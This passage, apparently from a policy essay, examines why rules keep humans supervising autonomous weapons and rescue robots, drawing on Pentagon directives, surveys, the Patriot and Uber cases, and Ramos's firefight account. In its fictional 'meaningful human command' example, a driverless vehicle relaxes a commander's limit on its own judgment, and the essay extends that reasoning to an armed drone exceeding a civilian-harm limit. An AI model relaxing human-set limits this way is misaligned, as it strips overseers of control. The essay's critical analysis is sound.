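A related reason for supervision is that the law of war requires people to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

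Others object that killing by machine violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death, because they have no morality and are not mortal themselves. But an artillery shell cannot consider its victims either. Defenders can reply that a gunner chose where to send the shell, but somebody also chose where to send the drone. The argument is strongest against software that selects individual people, and fairly weak against a weapon that targets radars.

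Commanders also want machines to carry out their plans. A drone might correctly identify an enemy bridge and lawfully destroy it an hour before the commander's own tanks needed to cross. The drone would not have malfunctioned, but a person who knew about the change of plan could have stopped it.

Finally, officials may want to reassure the public. In a 2016 study of autonomy, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board expected skepticism and resistance to autonomous weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). The board said the points in Directive 3000.09 most "relevant to public concerns" were that the policy bans no lethal autonomous weapon but puts each one through a much more rigorous review.

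These reasons call for different things from the person, which gives one way to tell them apart.

| Reason for the rule | What the person has to do | Does the reason survive if the machine proves better? |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the machine | Watch it and be able to take over | No |
| Responsibility | Know enough to answer for the decision | Yes |
| Law | Judge the target and the likely harm | Yes, though the machine may help |
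| Dignity | Choose each human target | Yes |
| The commander's intent | Set limits and update them | Yes |
| Public reassurance | Be visibly in charge | Until the public is persuaded |

Rule-writers can have several of these reasons at once. *Trusted Partners*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, says the US military pairs people with machines both to limit "unchecked machine autonomy" and to use human strengths such as judgment in context. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, emphasized the second reason. According to the Eisenhower School's *Spring 2016 Industry Study*, he defended what was apparently the policy of keeping people in charge of force as a statement of confidence in American troops.

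### If the machine made fewer mistakes

One way to test whether a supervision rule rests only on distrust of the machine is to ask whether its supporters would drop it if good evidence showed that the machine made fewer mistakes than a person doing the same job. Supporters who would still keep the rule have some other reason as well.

The test should instead ask whether people would still want the rule once supervision no longer reduced mistakes. People and machines make different mistakes, so a pair can do better than either alone. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions a person alone makes 30 mistakes and a machine alone makes ten. If a supervisor catches four of the machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules three of its good decisions, the total is nine, and supervision is still slightly safer. If the supervisor wrongly overrules eight good decisions, the total is 14, and the machine does better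 alone.

It is also hard to show that a machine is reliable. A drone that makes no mistakes in 300 test attacks could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 100, by the usual standard of 95 percent confidence. The tests are also little evidence of how it would perform in places or against enemies that the testers did not imagine.

Much of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does reflect distrust of unproven weapons. One of its stated purposes is to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and it requires a new review after a weapon changes substantially. But its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies however many tests a weapon passes. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) likewise has airmen decide when to use autonomy partly by how far they trust it and can verify it, and it allows the machine to take over from them in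 limited cases. But it also calls human decision-making on the use of force "a fundamental requirement". Better machines would change when airmen use autonomy, but this requirement, as written, would still apply.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that there were no specific guidelines on how a person should override a weapon. This is weak evidence against the claim that supervision rules express distrust. Officials who mainly wanted operators to catch the machine's errors would have had good reason to write such guidelines, but agencies often write vague safety rules.

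The Coons-Reed bill in the Senate would come close to making the reliability test law. Its duty to monitor a weapon could end if a review found the weapon safer and more reliable without monitoring, so that duty, at least, seems to rest on distrust.

The Senate committee's proposed ban on AI starting a nuclear launch would probably survive the test, partly because nobody could carry the test out. Early-warning software that looked for missiles once a minute would make about 526,000 checks a year, so even if it were wrong only once in 10 million checks, it would raise a false alarm about every 19 years. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged such an alarm to be false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger.

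Even perfect detection of a nuclear attack would not settle whether to launch. A president might decide against retaliating after a real attack, and no test can show whether that decision is right. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how nuclear forces already use automation in early warning, targeting and launch control, often with people controlling the decisions that come before a launch. Governments seem willing to trust machines with parts of the work while leaving the decision to launch to a person.

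Distrust is a good explanation for the duty to keep a drone in sight, because this rule fails the test. In 2016 most small drones had no dependable way to detect a helicopter, and the FAA already waives the rule for operators who have a substitute. Better technology can therefore replace this duty, but not the remote pilot's responsibility for the flight under Part 107, which the FAA can't waive.

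In 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned. This was not a supervision rule, but its wording assumed that a person would control the vehicles from elsewhere. RoboticsTomorrow's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015), a press release from a company that sold robotic vehicles, described the aim as removing soldiers from dangerous tasks. That would be a reason to want unmanned vehicles even if they performed somewhat worse than crewed ones. Congress could want many unmanned vehicles and still want a person to control each of them, so the goal and the later supervision rules don't show that officials changed their minds about machines.

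### What soldiers, rescuers and the public distrust

Soldiers and rescuers have distrusted some machines. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as quoted in Lawfare's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, reported a "lack of trust among operators" that their unmanned systems would work as planned. The board blamed the Pentagon more than the operators. Most of these systems had gone to the field to meet urgent wartime needs, without adequate training, support or plans for using them. Commanders who saw autonomy as a black box also tended to have an "us versus the computer" attitude.

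The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively, and in the same study stressed that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. It did not treat this supervision as a symptom of distrust. In 2016 the board again called for action to build trust, and recommended ten example projects to show what autonomy could do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* reports that the 2016 study asked for machines whose users could easily tell whether they were working reliably and within their competence, and could act if they were not. The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones* covers the study's list of barriers to trust. On this account, people are more willing to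 rely on a machine they can interrupt, so a firefighter may send a robot up a staircase because it has a stop button.

Experiments suggest that people's trust in a robot depends on how well it performs. When Hancock and colleagues pooled ten papers, trust had a correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance and only 0.09 with the user's characteristics. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) The pooled studies were few and early. The U.S. Army's later *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* described research in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when it had shown them its reasoning.

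Rescuers had practical reasons for their doubts. *Managing Risk in Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Robots* (Stormont and Allan, 2009) describes two runs with search-and-rescue robots at a 2005 mudslide in La Conchita, California. A lump of clay pulled a track off on the first run, and shag carpet did the same on the second. The rescuers watching concluded that the robots weren't reliable enough to be useful, even though a person was controlling them remotely on both runs. Their distrust seems to have been based on the robots' performance more than on prejudice.

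The case of SWORDS, the armed robots that the Army sent to Iraq, is harder to interpret. Hancock and colleagues say the robots went unused because soldiers did not trust them in dangerous situations. Stormont and Allan report instead that the Army never authorized the use of the guns. If they are right, soldiers had no chance to show whether they trusted the weapon, and the caution came from their superiors.

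Surveys of soldiers also mix different kinds of distrust. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed ground controllers, the troops who direct air strikes, and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones when supporting soldiers close to the enemy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that other military personnel dispute the finding and think troops are learning to trust drones. The drones in question had remote pilots, and the controllers may have doubted that someone far away would share their sense of danger, a concern that has little to do with autonomy. GovExec's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reported another survey, in which frontline personnel were apprehensive about working with robots.

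The best-known figures on public opinion come from a survey of 26 countries that the polling firm Ipsos conducted in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In that survey, 61 percent of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported it. Among opponents, 66 percent said such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 percent said they would be unaccountable. Those answers point to concerns about dignity and responsibility, which would remain even if the weapons became more accurate.

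However, people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and the campaign that paid for the Ipsos poll wanted a ban. In a survey experiment on a large sample of Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons with human operators. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. An earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz (2016) found that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when this would protect US troops. Distrust of the machine may therefore matter more to Americans than the Ipsos answers suggest, and many opponents might change their minds if the weapons proved accurate.

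### Who is distrusted

Even when a rule expresses distrust, it may not be aimed mainly at the machine. The Pentagon requires the military services to test weapons instead of taking the manufacturer's word for their performance. In the dispute over Claude, the maker called its own models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

Other rules restrict the people in charge. Directive 3000.09 forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in a way that needs review unless they have approval. The Air Force has gone further by letting a machine supervise the pilot. On its F-16 fighters, a system called Auto-GCAS takes the controls if the plane is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the system was credited with saving its first F-16 in Syria. The Air Force evidently accepts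 such an arrangement when the machine is better at the job and is used to prevent a death, which fits the reliability test quite well.

Even a drone that has passed every test can attack the wrong vehicle if an enemy feeds it false signals. A human supervisor helps only if the supervisor has information that the enemy hasn't also corrupted. The communications link between supervisor and drone can also be a weakness. In 2009 the US military acknowledged that militants in Iraq had intercepted video from its drones, reportedly with software that cost $26. The militants could not steer the aircraft, but an attacker can target any link that carries an operator's commands.

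Some people distrust the government that owns the weapon. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, and a government that needs fewer soldiers for an attack has fewer people who might do so. A more reliable machine would increase this worry, because it would do exactly what the government wanted. An operator employed by the same government is a fairly weak protection. The notices and reports that Congress requires address the problem more directly, although Congress uses them to supervise officials rather than the weapon.

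### When supervision does harm

Supervision can create false confidence. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* reports that people were supervising the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but deferred to the machine. This is a serious objection to any rule that counts a human supervisor as a safeguard without measuring which errors that person catches. It is a weaker objection to requiring somebody to answer for the attack, since a commander can be responsible for a decision without being good at spotting software errors. A rule meant mainly to reassure the public could do more harm than no rule, because people might accept a dangerous weapon believing that somebody was checking it.

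A second objection is that supervision can lead to deaths. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compares supervised and autonomous robots over 16 search-and-rescue missions. One operator recalled the urge to intervene: "you just want to take over because you don't trust them". Some takeovers made the robots roll over and damaged them. After the autonomous runs, one operator said, "I think I might rely on the autonomy a bit more." Supervision can also delay a rescue by half an hour if a search robot has to wait five minutes for approval at each of six doors. The Eisenhower School study suggested that refusing to use autonomy fully might one day seem unethical.

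Whether a supervision rule expresses distrust depends on what happens when the machine waits. A drone that holds its fire for five minutes may lose a target, but bystanders stay alive. A search robot that halts for five minutes protects almost nobody, unless entering the next room is likely to make it collapse on survivors. The same approval step can therefore be reasonable for the drone and harmful for the search robot. Missile defense is an exception among weapons because waiting puts the crew at risk.

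The third objection is that the supervisor ends up taking the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticized Uber's weak safety oversight. The company had disabled automatic emergency braking when the car drove itself and relied on the driver to step in. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

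The driver was at fault, but so was the company that gave one bored person the job of catching rare failures. This outcome is wrong under the responsibility argument, because nobody can fairly answer for something they had no real chance to prevent. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful control as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and traceable responsibility. A rule that requires only traceable responsibility will produce scapegoats. Naming more people as responsible would help, and the plan proposed in *Active Trust Management* covers commanders, technicians and manufacturers as well as the immediate user.

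### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think the demand for control is a mistake. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, define meaningful human control as directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They argue that an enemy can jam the communications link this requires, and that constant intervention sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", based on how many Western armies direct their officers. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate decides how to do the job.

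In a fictional example, a soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and helicopters can't fly because of enemy missiles. The commander puts the soldier in a driverless vehicle, which proposes a fast exposed route, a slow hidden one and one in between. The commander picks the middle route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that it is in a communications dead zone, and takes the detour. The commander approves afterward, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

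Few people would object to that decision. On a 40-minute journey, the difference between 5 and 7 percent is 48 seconds, and stopping might have killed the soldier. But the vehicle relaxed a human limit because it judged that the commander's wider purpose required it. The same reasoning would let an armed drone that had lost its link attack after calculating a 7 percent chance of harming civilians, even if its limit was 5 percent. Under the rolling text in Geneva, a weapon could not significantly change its own mission limits without human intervention, which seems the better rule for weapons. A command model could still work if the commander specified which limits were firm and which the machine could relax.

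Changing the word doesn't reduce the need for trust, either. Armies that use this style of command rely on mutual trust between officers and subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't take part in mutual trust, so the commander must instead gain confidence in it through testing and training together. The commander needs more of that confidence when they can't intervene. Hepworth and colleagues also want to hold the whole unit accountable. They are right that somebody always chose to deploy the machine, but unless the rules name that person, it can easily become unclear who in a large unit is responsible.

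The proposal may change less in practice than its name suggests, because the United States and the United Kingdom already accept weapons that operate within preset limits without constant human monitoring.

### A soldier's case for human judgment

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a 27-hour firefight in August 2009 in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

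Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, and that AI might have helped him that day by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But a child crouching beside a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers can read such a scene in ways that software cannot, because AI computes but does not judge.

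Ramos's story is awkward evidence for this. An experienced leader with good information and elite troops made the wrong judgment, and nothing in the account shows that a machine would have done worse. A machine given the same intercepts and reports might well have made the same mistake, since they all supported the same conclusion. Ramos also makes a strong prediction about reliability, because he thinks the limits of AI in close combat are structural and that more data and computing power will not remove them. Much of his case is therefore distrust of the machine, and good enough results from tests in realistic streets would weaken it.

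The other part is what Ramos did after the shooting, and test results would not affect it. He could explain to his commander what he had known and why he had given the order, and accept the consequences. If software had chosen the target, the wounded men's families could still have asked who decided to rely on it there, and a log of its sensor data would not have been an adequate answer.
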